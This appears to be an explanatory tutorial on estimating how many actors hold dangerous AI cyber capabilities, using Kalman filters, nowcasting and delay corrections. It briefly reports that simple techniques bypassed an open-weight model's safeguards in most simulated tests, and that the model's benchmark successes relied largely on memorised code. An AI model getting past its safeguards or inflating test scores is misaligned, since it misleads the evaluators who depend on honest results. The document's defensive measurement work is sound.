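# Estimating how many actors hold a dangerous AI capability from incomplete indicators

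## What is counted and why it cannot be seen directly

Nobody can look up how many actors hold a dangerous AI capability, such as the ability to break into a corporate network without human help. Some developers publish their models and test results, but others keep them private, and a military programme or someone who has stolen a model has good reason to stay silent. Governments, AI companies and security researchers therefore estimate the number from *indicators*, meaning anything observable that varies with it, such as a model release, a test score, a purchase of chips or a report of misuse. In practice, they want to know how many other actors have a capability today, given that one developer has reached it.

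Cyberattack is the best-documented case. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected defenders. Anthropic described it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. By late September comparable models had arrived, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a paper written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Its example was GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this is an interested party's judgement. Even if it is entirely correct, the number of holders that month could be two, several thousand or far higher, depending on what "capability", "actor" and "hold" mean.

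### Why defenders and regulators want the number

People estimate how many actors hold a dangerous capability mainly to learn how much time is left to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the gap between the best restricted models and the best downloadable ones as preparation time for defenders, and measures it at some months. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". She argues that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, so few actors can do it, while reproducing a level of capability that somebody has already reached gets cheaper, so more and more actors can do that. She concludes that restricting access can delay the spread of a fixed capability but not prevent it indefinitely, and that defenders should use the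 delay to harden what they protect.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case and defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. Adaptation in this sense requires an estimate of that level. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, arguing that governments cannot win the fight to keep Mythos-class models from bad actors and should prepare for one on every desk.

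The number can also reverse a decision. OpenAI restricts its strongest cyber models to members of a programme named Daybreak. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch, some security researchers complain that the limits on the programme's defender tier leave them worse off than attackers who run downloadable models with the guardrails removed. The limits protect people if hardly anyone outside the programme has the capability, but they mainly slow down defenders if thousands of attackers already have it.

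### The capability and its threshold

Counting the actors that hold a dangerous capability requires a stated capability and a pass mark. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ties a dangerous capability to a particular actor, a particular harmful outcome and a threshold beyond which that outcome becomes feasible. In practice the threshold is usually a pass mark on a test, and raising or lowering it slightly changes the count a good deal.

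The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) reported that four closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten. Five models therefore qualify if one success in ten is enough, but only two if the pass mark is six in ten. The same assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 reached it on none, so it would not be counted if that outcome were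 the threshold.

The count depends as much on the choice of test as on the pass mark. When GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, no model had yet finished the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The number of capable models that day was therefore two by the first test and zero by the second. The ranking of models can also change with the test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports results from the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, against nine of ten for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (the two sets of scenarios were not identical). But GLM-5.3 and another downloadable Chinese model matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI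 and OpenAI on a benchmark of planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

The threshold also has to stay fixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 has crossed the level of Claude Mythos Preview, while the US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, placed it about four months behind the leading US systems. Both can be true because Lambert compares GLM-5.3 with a fixed level from April, while NIST compares it with a frontier that had since advanced.

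### The actor, and what it means to hold a capability

An actor can be a model (loosely speaking), a company, a state or a group of people. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* lists results from Irregular in which four models had each completed at least one scenario: GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. They come from four companies in two countries. A later release from Z.ai would add to the number of models but not to the number of companies or countries.

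The number of holders depends on what "holding" means. In the narrowest sense, a holder has built a model that passes the test, and a handful of companies have done so. A wider definition includes everyone who has downloaded, bought or stolen the model's parameters, the trained numbers that make it work. The widest also includes customers who use the model through a service. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so one developer can account for thousands of holders. OpenAI can presumably name them, but an outside analyst can't. It is less clear whether ordinary subscribers count. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A subscriber who cannot get past them has access to the model but does not have the capability at the tested level.

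In the most demanding sense, an actor holds a capability only if it can use it to effect. CSIS describes each actor as already having some of the money, skills, materials and access it needs, with AI supplying some of what is missing. The same model therefore helps a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state in different ways. Biology evidence cited by CSIS shows how wide the gap between writing a plan and carrying it out can be. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a 153-person trial of models from mid-2025, AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the laboratory work. Lambert makes the same point about hacking. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user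 who visited it, but an attacker would still have had to get victims to the page.

The useful definition for questions about preparation time lies between these extremes. A *holder* is an actor that can use the capability at a stated level, whether it built, downloaded or stole the model or has access to it. The number of holders that could succeed against a well-defended target is a separate, smaller count.

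### What an open-weight release does to the count

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The release of GLM-5.3 shows how this affects a count of holders. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and gave access to selected security partners, but held back the parameters for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported. At that point the holders were Z.ai and those partners, and Z.ai could have listed them all. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai put the parameters online only after a safety evaluation with the partners, and from then on anyone could download them.

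It helps to split the total. Leaving out double counting,

$$N = D + S + C,$$

where $N$ is the number of holders, $D$ the developers, $S$ those with access through a service and $C$ those who run a copy that somebody else trained. The announcement raised $D$ by one and $S$ by a few. The release left $D$ where it was and raised $C$ by an amount that no register records. A download counter doesn't fill the gap, because it counts files: one company may fetch the same file fifty times, and one download may supply fifty people. UK AISI stresses that people can pass copies on and run them on private systems beyond any monitoring, and that the developer can never call them back. So $C$ has no obvious way down.

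Few of the usual barriers reduce the number of possible holders. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at its attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The built-in refusals are also a weak barrier. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The remaining barriers are whether an actor wants to use the model and has the skill to do so, and download records don't show either.

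### Late, partial and indirect indicators

Indicators arrive after a *reporting delay*, the time between an actor's acquiring the capability and the first record of it that an analyst can see. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 almost five weeks after the model was announced, and Irregular's results followed at the end of October. The true delay is longer, because Z.ai had the capability from the day it finished training the model, and it has no duty to publish that date. Anyone who wants today's number must therefore estimate it before such records come in, and statisticians call this kind of estimate a *nowcast*.

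Other holders never appear, however long the analyst waits. UK AISI's comparison tested two open-weight models, picked as likely leaders at the time of release, which is a sensible way to measure a gap but not a full count. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why more holders may go unseen. Regulators have relied on powerful models needing huge data centres, which are few and hard to hide. Watching data centres does not catch small models, decentralised training or privately modified copies of open-weight models. A true holder's *detection probability* is the chance that it appears in a given source. This is close to one for a company that sells a famous model and close to zero for an intelligence service that runs a downloaded copy offline.

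An indicator nearly always measures a stand-in for the capability. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders, does not penalise moves that would set off alarms, and contains a path that its designers put there deliberately. Memorisation can also inflate a score. In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that recalls the original file may need little skill to notice what has changed. Scores can also be too low. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

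### Missed holders, false alarms and the confirmed minimum

These defects can make the count leave out a holder of the capability (a *missed holder*) or include a non-holder (a *false alarm*), as might happen with a model that passed a test from memory. Chance alone can cause a miss. Suppose a model completes The Last Ones one time in ten on average. The probability that it fails ten independent attempts is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so a test of the standard length would miss it about a third of the time.

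A *confirmed minimum* counts only the holders for which there is direct evidence. For example, at least five models have finished The Last Ones, provided the five results are genuine. Such a count gives very little information about the total. The organisations on public record as having used GLM-5.3 to find or exploit flaws include Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular, Epoch AI and A Security (the firm behind the web-application benchmark). The confirmed minimum for this open-weight model is therefore six, but all six are developers or testers, and the real figure is almost certainly higher. The number of known solvers of The Last Ones rose from two in May to five in July, but more testing can raise a minimum as easily as more capable models can. An *estimate* adds an allowance for undetected holders, which requires an assumption about detection probability.

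### Intervals, variances and logarithmic scales

An *interval* is a range that expresses how far off an estimate may be. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Realtid. If the attempts were independent, the usual formula gives 95% intervals of roughly 9% to 15% and 10% to 17%. The two overlap so much that the test cannot show which model is better. Over many uses of the method, 95 in 100 of its 95% intervals should contain the true value. Less data makes an interval wider, which is why UK AISI / CAISI give Kimi K3, scored on a single benchmark, a wider one than the other models. An interval covers only the errors its method accounts for, so it leaves out errors from memorised answers and untested actors.

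The *variance* measures how widely possible values scatter around their average. If an analyst thinks 4, 6 and 11 holders are equally likely, the average is 7. The distances from it are 3, 1 and 4, and the variance is the average of their squares, $(9 + 1 + 16)/3 \approx 8.7$. Its square root, about 2.9, is the *standard deviation*, which is easier to picture because it is in units of holders.

On a *logarithmic scale*, equal steps stand for equal multiplications. UK AISI / CAISI score cyber ability on such a scale, where 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model that solves half the tasks would solve 91% with 400 more points and 99% with 800 more. Such scales suit quantities that grow by multiplying. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval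 from 5.3 to 13 months. The ends of that interval are uneven distances from the estimate in months but almost equally far from it in ratio, a factor of about 1.6 below and 1.5 above. The number of holders may well behave like this after an open-weight release. "A hundred, give or take a factor of three" runs from about 33 to 300, whereas "a hundred, give or take two hundred" would include negative numbers.

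## Theory: tracking a hidden count with a Kalman filter

Suppose an analyst estimated ten holders last month and a new indicator points to fourteen. The new figure is noisy and the old one is out of date, so the best estimate lies between them. The *Kalman filter* is the standard rule for deciding where. It updates the estimate of a hidden quantity, and the variance of that estimate, each time an observation arrives. Rudolf Kálmán invented it in 1960, and engineers use it to navigate spacecraft. Central banks use it to estimate the present state of the economy from late and incomplete statistics, a problem similar to counting holders.

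### The two equations

A Kalman filter needs a *state-space model*, which has one equation for how the hidden quantity changes and another for how observations depend on it. Let $N(t)$ be the number of holders in month $t$ that the indicators could pick up (possibly fewer than all of them), and let $x(t)$ be its natural logarithm. Then

$$x(t) = x(t-1) + g + w(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t) + e(t).$$

Here $g$ is the average monthly growth, and $w$ is a random departure from it with mean zero and variance $Q$. The logarithm of the indicator's reading is $y$, and its error $e$ has mean zero and variance $R$. On the log scale, $g = 0.05$ means growth of about 5% a month. With $Q = 0.01$, the standard deviation of $w$ is 0.1, so in about two months out of three the count changes by between −5% and +16%. With $R = 0.16$, a reading is typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

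Each month has two steps. The *prediction* carries the old estimate $\hat{x}$ and its variance $P$ forward, before anyone looks at new data (the arrow means "replace by"):

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + g, \qquad P \leftarrow P + Q.$$

The variance grows because another month of random change has gone by. The *update* then brings in the reading:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x} + K\,(y - \hat{x}), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)\,P.$$

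The difference $y - \hat{x}$ is the surprise, and the estimate moves by a fraction $K$ of it, called the *gain*. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) derives the gain by treating the prediction and the reading as two imperfect measurements of the same thing. If their errors are unrelated, a weighted average that puts weight $\alpha$ on the reading has variance $(1-\alpha)^2P + \alpha^2R$. Setting the derivative to zero to minimize this variance gives $\alpha = P/(P+R)$, which is $K$. A very noisy reading (large $R$) therefore barely moves the estimate, while a nearly exact one almost replaces it. Even a poor reading gets some weight and lowers the variance, because it raises the reciprocal of the variance from $1/P$ to $1/P + 1/R$.

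This derivation does not require the errors to follow the bell-shaped normal (or Gaussian) curve, and Pei and colleagues call it a common misconception that the filter does. The analyst does assume a normal curve when turning the variance into a 95% interval, $\hat{x} \pm 1.96\sqrt{P}$.

### Three months of an invented example

In an invented case, $g = 0.05$ and $Q = 0.01$. In month 0 the estimate is 10 holders, so $\hat{x} = \ln 10 \approx 2.303$, with $P = 0.04$.

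For month 1 the prediction is 2.353, or 10.5 holders, with variance 0.05. A noisy indicator ($R = 0.16$) then reads 14, whose logarithm is 2.639. The gain is $0.05/0.21 \approx 0.24$, so the estimate moves about a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 2.421, or 11.3 holders. The variance falls to 0.038. No readings arrive in months 2 and 3, so only the prediction step applies. The estimate rises by 5% a month and the interval widens.

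| Month | New data | Variance $P$ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting estimate | 0.040 | 10.0 | 6.8 to 14.8 |
| 1 | noisy reading of 14 | 0.038 | 11.3 | 7.7 to 16.5 |
| 2 | none | 0.048 | 11.8 | 7.7 to 18.2 |
| 3 | none | 0.058 | 12.4 | 7.8 to 19.9 |
| 3, rerun | precise report of 9 for month 1 | 0.028 | 10.4 | 7.5 to 14.5 |

The noisy reading hardly narrowed the interval, because it did little more than offset one month of drift. Even with a reading of the same quality every month indefinitely, the variance would only fall to about 0.035, which still leaves an interval of a factor of 1.4 either way.

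A precise report ($R = 0.01$) arrives in month 3 with a count of 9 for month 1. The analyst has to go back to month 1, update with both readings, and predict forward again. The estimate for month 1 becomes 9.4 holders with a variance of 0.008, and predicting forward two months gives 10.4 for month 3. Entering the report as if it described month 3 would have given an estimate of 9.4, which is too low, and an interval of 7.9 to 11.3, which is much too narrow.

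The cost of a late report follows from the first equation. Over $L$ months,

$$x(t) = x(t-L) + Lg + w(t-L+1) + \dots + w(t),$$

so a lag of $L$ months adds $L$ independent shocks and hence $L \cdot Q$ to the variance. This assumes that $g$ is exactly right. If the analyst has only an estimate of $g$, the lag also adds $L^2$ times the variance of that estimate. The square appears because an error in $g$ pushes the same way every month, whereas the monthly shocks partly cancel.

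If the standard deviation of $g$ is 0.03, a perfect count is good to within a factor of about 1.5 after three months and 2.7 after a year (2.0 if $g$ were certain). The roughly five weeks that CAISI took to publish on GLM-5.3 would then matter little. But if a report on a secret programme surfaced two years late, the present count would be uncertain by a factor of more than five, even if the report was exact for the date it described.

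An analyst can also let the data revise $g$, by making it a second hidden quantity alongside $x$. The equations then take the matrix form that *A Step by Step Mathematical Derivation and Tutorial on Kalman Filters* (2019) derives:

$$P \leftarrow \Phi P \Phi^{\mathsf T} + Q, \qquad K = P H^{\mathsf T}\,(H P H^{\mathsf T} + R)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $\Phi$ describes how each month's hidden quantities depend on the previous month's (here, $g$ adds to $x$), and $H$ describes how the readings depend on the hidden quantities. With one hidden quantity and one reading, the filter reduces to the earlier rule.

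### Several indicators of one hidden factor

A real tracker would have several indicators: downloads of open-weight models, test results, reports of misuse. The simplest assumption is that they all reflect one hidden factor, each in its own way:

$$y_i(t) = a_i + \lambda_i\, x(t) + e_i(t).$$

The offset $a_i$ lets indicator $i$ read consistently high or low, and the *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly it responds to the number of holders. If downloads grow by 2% whenever the number of holders grows by 1%, their loading is 2. As long as the errors are unrelated, the analyst can apply the update one indicator at a time, and Pei and colleagues show that this is as accurate as processing them all together. Three readings with a loading of 1 and $R = 0.16$ carry as much information as one such reading with $R = 0.053$.

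Economists have applied a related idea to AI models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one capability number per model from a table of benchmark scores that is incomplete because no benchmark covers every model. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which corresponds to $a_i$, and a "discrimination", which corresponds to $\lambda_i$ and measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model can then have a score on the common scale even if it has no results for most of the benchmarks.

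Errors are often related, however. News stories about AI misuse may all come from one company's report, and two download counters may count the same files. Ahmad (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking*, simulated this problem for an assessor who infers software companies' engineering capabilities from surveys and automatic records. In the simulation, each capability had two automatic sources whose errors had a correlation of 0.65, and the filter accounted for this correlation to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

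The correction for correlated errors can be large. If ten indicators each have $R = 0.16$ and their errors are independent, their average has variance 0.016. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.65, the variance is 0.11, and adding more such indicators cannot bring it below 0.104. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.6.

### Staggered releases and the news in them

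Central banks deal with late indicators every month. US growth figures come out about four weeks after the quarter ends. Until then, surveys, employment figures and industrial output arrive on different days and cover different months. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents a model for this stream, with about 200 monthly series in 35 releases. Some series run to the current month and others stop a month or more earlier, so the data have what the paper calls a "jagged edge". Cutting every series back to the last month they all cover would throw away the newest data.

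Their solution is to treat a figure that has not come out yet as an observation with infinite error variance. When $R = \infty$, the gain $K$ is zero, so the estimate stays at its prediction, as in month 2 of the invented example. The estimate can therefore be updated with whichever series are already out. Giannone and colleagues use the cut-back table only to estimate the loadings and the other fixed parameters. They then run a *Kalman smoother* over all the data, including the jagged edge. A smoother adds a backward pass to the filter, so later figures also improve the estimates for earlier months, which is a systematic way of going back to month 1.

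Treating missing data as uninformative is safe only if their absence is unrelated to the hidden quantity. Ahmad warns that records can disappear during a difficult period and that the filter does not correct for this. The problem looks worse for AI. If developers stop publishing cyber scores because their models have become dangerous, the missing scores are evidence that more actors hold the capability, but the filter ignores that evidence.

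When a figure does come out, part of it is usually no surprise. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, showed how to extract the rest, which they call the *news*, and how to link it to the change in the estimate. The link is a weighted sum:

$$\text{revision} = \sum_j b_j \,\bigl(y_j - \text{the model's forecast of } y_j\bigr).$$

The weight $b_j$ depends on how closely indicator $j$ is tied to the target and how noisy the indicator is. A figure that exactly matches its forecast does not change the estimate, even if it looks dramatic in the press. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) describes the formula as a generalisation of the usual Kalman update to data that arrive at different times.

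In the invented example, the estimate for month 1 was 11.3 holders before the late report arrived, so the forecast for the report was also 11.3. The report read 9. On the log scale the news is −0.224, and its weight is $0.038/0.048 \approx 0.79$. The revision is therefore −0.177, which multiplies the month-3 estimate by 0.84 and takes it from 12.4 to 10.4. This matches the rerun, and the calculation also lets the analyst tell a minister which report moved the estimate and by how much.

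Repeating the decomposition for each release shows how the estimate changed over time and which data changed it. In *Nowcasting*, Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) traced their model's estimates of euro-area growth in the last quarter of 2008, updating them twice a month from July. The estimates stayed fairly flat until the October business surveys came in well below forecast and caused the first large downward revision, which later surveys confirmed. Figures on actual output, which take two to three months to appear, contributed larger revisions towards the end.

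The order of release also matters. If two indicators carry identical information, only the first one released improves the estimate, because the model can then forecast the other exactly. Giannone and colleagues found something close to this in the US data, where industrial production added almost nothing after earlier releases were included, while an early regional business survey mattered a lot. Someone choosing indicators of AI capability should therefore consider both how early each one arrives and how accurate it is.

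### What the data cannot determine

The example took $Q$ and $R$ as given, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same readings. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* (2015), which draws its lessons for biology, simulated models as simple as the one above and found that the estimates of both the parameters and the hidden quantity could be badly wrong. This happened most often when measurement error was much larger than the real month-to-month change, which is when a filter is most needed. Giving the model the true measurement error reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the invented example $R$ is sixteen times $Q$, so an analyst with a few years of monthly readings should probably take the two variances from outside evidence and try several values.

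A worse problem arises if the indicators miss some holders altogether. Let $N$ now be the total number of holders, and suppose that every indicator picks up the same constant share $c$ of them. Then

$$y(t) = x(t) + \log c + e(t).$$

The logarithm of the number of visible holders is $z(t) = x(t) + \log c$. Since $\log c$ never changes, $z$ grows by $g + w(t)$ each month and $y(t) = z(t) + e(t)$. These are the two original equations with $z$ in place of $x$. A world with 20 holders of whom half are visible produces the same readings as a world with 1,000 holders of whom 1% are visible. So $x$ is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it. A starting estimate helps only if it came from a complete count.

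The filter's output does not reveal this problem. Suppose 100 actors hold the capability and the indicators detect 10 of them. With a precise reading every month ($R = 0.01$), the estimate settles near 10, with a 95% interval of about 8.6 to 11.7. Each extra indicator with the same blind spot narrows the interval further around the wrong number. Pei and colleagues note that the usual filter assumes instruments have no systematic error, and that averaging many readings does not reduce such an error. Ahmad calls a filter that treats a biased survey as unbiased "confidently wrong".

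His remedy is to add the survey's offset to the model as another hidden quantity. This works because his automatic records have no offset, so they fix the level of the estimate. In the simulation, the 90% intervals contained the true value 90.3% of the time. But he had built the simulation so that those records had no offset, and he says that without such a source the offset and the capability would be confounded. To count holders this way, an analyst would need at least one source whose coverage they know independently. Estimating $c$ takes a different kind of evidence, such as the overlap between separate lists of holders.

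The growth rate can still be estimated if the visible share $c$ is constant, because $\log c$ cancels when one month is subtracted from the next. An analyst can therefore learn that the number of holders is rising by 5% a month without knowing whether it is 20 or 1,000. *The Price of Intelligence* relies on a similar fact, that rescaling its capability scores doesn't affect its monthly price changes as long as the rescaling stays constant over time. It tests for drift because drift would not cancel. The visible share of holders seems likely to drift. If the number of holders grows by 5% a month while the visible share shrinks at the same rate, the visible count stays flat and the filter shows no growth. An open-weight release could easily have this effect, because its copies go unrecorded.

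The interval should also include the uncertainty about $c$. Suppose the analyst is 95% confident that $c$ lies between 10% and 50%, with a bell curve on the log scale. The month-3 estimate of 10.4 visible holders then becomes 47 holders in total, with an interval from 20 to 111. Even if the analyst knew the number of visible holders exactly, the total would still be uncertain by a factor of 2.2 in either direction.

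### Small counts and sudden jumps

All the intervals so far assume normal errors on the log scale. Bańbura and colleagues caution that the filter's measure of uncertainty is valid only if the errors are Gaussian and the model is well specified, so they judged their model by its past errors. A count of holders departs from these assumptions in several ways.

The number of holders is a whole number and often a small one. An estimate of 2 with a log variance of 0.04 has an interval of 1.4 to 3.0. Since 2 is practically the only whole number in that range, the interval implies a near-certainty that the analyst never had. Small counts also cause problems with the readings. If each of three holders has an even chance of appearing in a source, the source shows none of them one time in eight, and zero has no logarithm. With 300 holders, the same source would show about 150, give or take 17. The error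 variance therefore depends on the count, but the filter takes $R$ as an input set independently of the count.

Acquisition is also largely irreversible, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Yet with $g = 0.05$ and $Q = 0.01$, the model implies a 31% chance that the count falls in any given month. The model can also put the count below the confirmed minimum. If investigators had named eight holders by month 3, the rerun estimate of 10.4 would still imply a probability of about 6% that there were fewer than eight.

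The filter's estimates are worst after a sudden release. Suppose a developer publishes its parameters and the number of visible holders goes from 12 to 1,200 within a month. Under the filter's model, this is a shock of more than 45 standard deviations, which is effectively impossible. When the noisy indicator reads 1,200, the filter moves its estimate about a quarter of the way on the log scale, to 36 holders, with an interval of 25 to 53. That interval is proportionally no wider than the one after the mild surprise of month 1, because the formula for $P$ doesn't depend on the readings. Even if every later reading were exactly right, the estimate wouldn't come within a factor of 1.5 of the truth until the tenth.

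Economists have met milder versions of this problem. In *Nowcasting with daily data*, Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2011) call their own model "obviously misspecified" and the assumption of normal errors "particularly unrealistic" for daily figures. They defend the model with a proof that its estimates are robust to such errors when it uses many series, but this is little help to someone with five indicators of AI capability. A 2013 survey by Bańbura and colleagues still listed "rare big shocks" as a subject for future research.

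A *jump model* adds such shocks to the first equation:

$$x(t) = x(t-1) + g + w(t) + J(t)\,S(t),$$

where $J(t)$ is usually 0 but equals 1 with a small probability, and $S(t)$ is the size of the jump. A surprising reading now has two possible explanations, a bad measurement or a real jump, and the analyst compares how well each accounts for it. Say that a jump has a 2% chance each month and multiplies the count by about ten (on the log scale, a mean of 2.3 and a variance of 1), and that the forecast is 12 with $P = 0.05$ and $R = 0.16$. A reading of 24 then leaves the probability of a jump at only 1%, since measurement error explains a doubling well enough. A reading of 60 raises it to 77%, and one of 120 to almost 100%. After a reading of 60 the estimate has two humps, one near 18 holders and a likelier one near 66. A single interval would describe that badly, but the next reading would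 probably settle the matter.

The date of an open-weight release is public, as it was for GLM-5.3, so the analyst can raise $Q$ for that month without waiting for a surprising reading. Raising it from 0.01 to 4 allows the count to change by up to a factor of 50 in either direction. It also raises the gain on the next reading to 0.96, so the estimate follows the new data almost completely. The analyst still needs the jump probability for unannounced events, such as the theft of a model.

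Once the model has whole numbers, one-way changes and jumps, the formulas for $\hat{x}$ and $P$ no longer apply, and analysts use a *particle filter* instead. This replaces the bell curve with thousands of simulated histories, or particles, each with its own number of holders. Every month the computer updates each particle according to the model, for example by adding a random whole number of new holders and occasionally a large batch. It weights each particle by the probability of getting the actual reading if there were that many holders. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so histories that fit the data are copied and the others drop out. The middle 95% of the particles give the interval.

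In a small example of the weighting, four equally likely particles have 1, 2, 3 and 5 holders, and each holder appears in a source with probability 0.5. The source shows two holders. The probability of that is zero with one holder, 0.25 with two, 0.375 with three and 0.3125 with five. The weights become 0, 27%, 40% and 33%, which gives an average of 3.4 holders. The one-holder particle is below the confirmed minimum of two and gets zero weight without any special rule. The same calculation would also work if the source showed no holders.

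To use this flexibility, the analyst must choose the probability and size of jumps, and one or two past releases give little evidence about either. Snellman (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network*, notes that a particle filter can handle nonlinear and non-normal processes, but that all conventional methods need a fully specified model before estimation. He trained a neural network to find the hidden factor without such a model, and it was often about 20% more accurate than the Kalman filter on simulated data that broke the Kalman assumptions. But the network learned from 800 time periods, which would be 67 years of monthly readings. No choice of filter helps with the constant share, either. A particle with 200 holders and a visible share of 5% fits a record of ten visible holders almost exactly as well as one with 100 holders and a share of 10%, so the filter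 keeps both, and the analyst can choose between them only by prior judgement about $c$.

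## Theory: correcting for late reports and undetected holders

A Kalman filter can track the holders that indicators detect, but it cannot determine what share of all holders those are. People who count infections, rare animals or crime victims face the same problem. They estimate how many they have missed from evidence that the filter doesn't use: how late earlier reports arrived, how often repeated searches find the same person or animal, and how much separate lists overlap.

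### Reporting delays

Suppose analysts know of three actors that acquired a capability last quarter, and that in the past they had learned of 30% of a quarter's acquisitions by this point. The natural estimate is $3/0.3 = 10$. In general, if $n$ acquisitions are known and $F$ is the share normally known by now,

$$\hat N = \frac{n}{F}.$$

Insurers use such corrections for claims that customers have yet to file, and epidemiologists use them for patients whose records have not yet arrived. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak*, which tracked a bacterial epidemic day by day, treats the correction as the "occurred but not reported" problem that the statistician Lawless described in 1994. Without the correction, recent counts are systematically too low, as *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2019) points out.

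With only three known cases, the estimate is very rough. If acquisitions happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. For a count of 3, the usual 95% interval for the underlying average is 0.6 to 8.8, and dividing by 0.3 gives about 2 to 29. The lower end is below the three holders already known because this interval describes the average for quarters like this one. The 95% interval for the number of acquisitions that actually took place is 3 to 26.

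The share $F$ has to come from past delays, and it is easy to get wrong. In this invented record, the analyst is looking back at the end of September:

| Quarter of acquisition | Known in the same quarter | Became known one quarter later | Became known two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| April to June | 4 | 4 | not yet over |
| July to September | 3 | not yet over | not yet over |

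Of the 21 acquisitions in the table, 10 became known in the quarter when they happened. That suggests $F = 48\%$ and only 6.3 acquisitions in the last quarter. But the recent acquisitions with long delays are missing from the table, so the delays in it are shorter than delays in general. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. (It also distorts estimates of how fast developers catch up with each other if gaps that are still open are left out.)

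The remedy is to compare only acquisitions that have had equal time to become known. Of the 14 acquisitions from January to June that became known within one quarter, 7 (50%) became known in the quarter they occurred. Of the 10 from January to March, 6 (60%) became known within one quarter. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 30% in the example.

The method assumes that delays have not changed and that every acquisition surfaces within the longest delay on record. If developers have become more secretive and only 15% of last quarter's acquisitions are known by now, three known cases imply 20 acquisitions rather than 10. The correction also cannot account for an intelligence service that never appears in any record, because it is missing from every row of the table. If half of all acquisitions stay secret permanently, the true figure is again about 20.

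The correction works best when a register eventually includes nearly everything it is meant to cover. *Estimating the undercoverage of a sampling frame due to reporting delays* used it to predict how many new British businesses had not yet reached the official register, based on businesses that joined between January 1995 and March 1998. The correction suits new companies because they have to deal with the authorities sooner or later. It is less suited to downloaded AI models, because nobody has to register them and some holders may never be recorded.

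### Back-calculation from later events

To correct for delays in this way, the analyst must know when each known holder acquired the capability. But a report of misuse usually shows only that somebody had it by a certain date. Brookmeyer and Gail had this problem with HIV in the 1980s, when doctors could count new AIDS cases but not the infections that had caused them years earlier. Their method, *back-calculation*, uses the case counts to estimate the earlier infections.

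Let $A(s)$ be the number of acquisitions in quarter $s$, and $f(d)$ the probability that an actor's first visible event comes $d$ quarters after its acquisition. The expected number of first events in quarter $t$ is then

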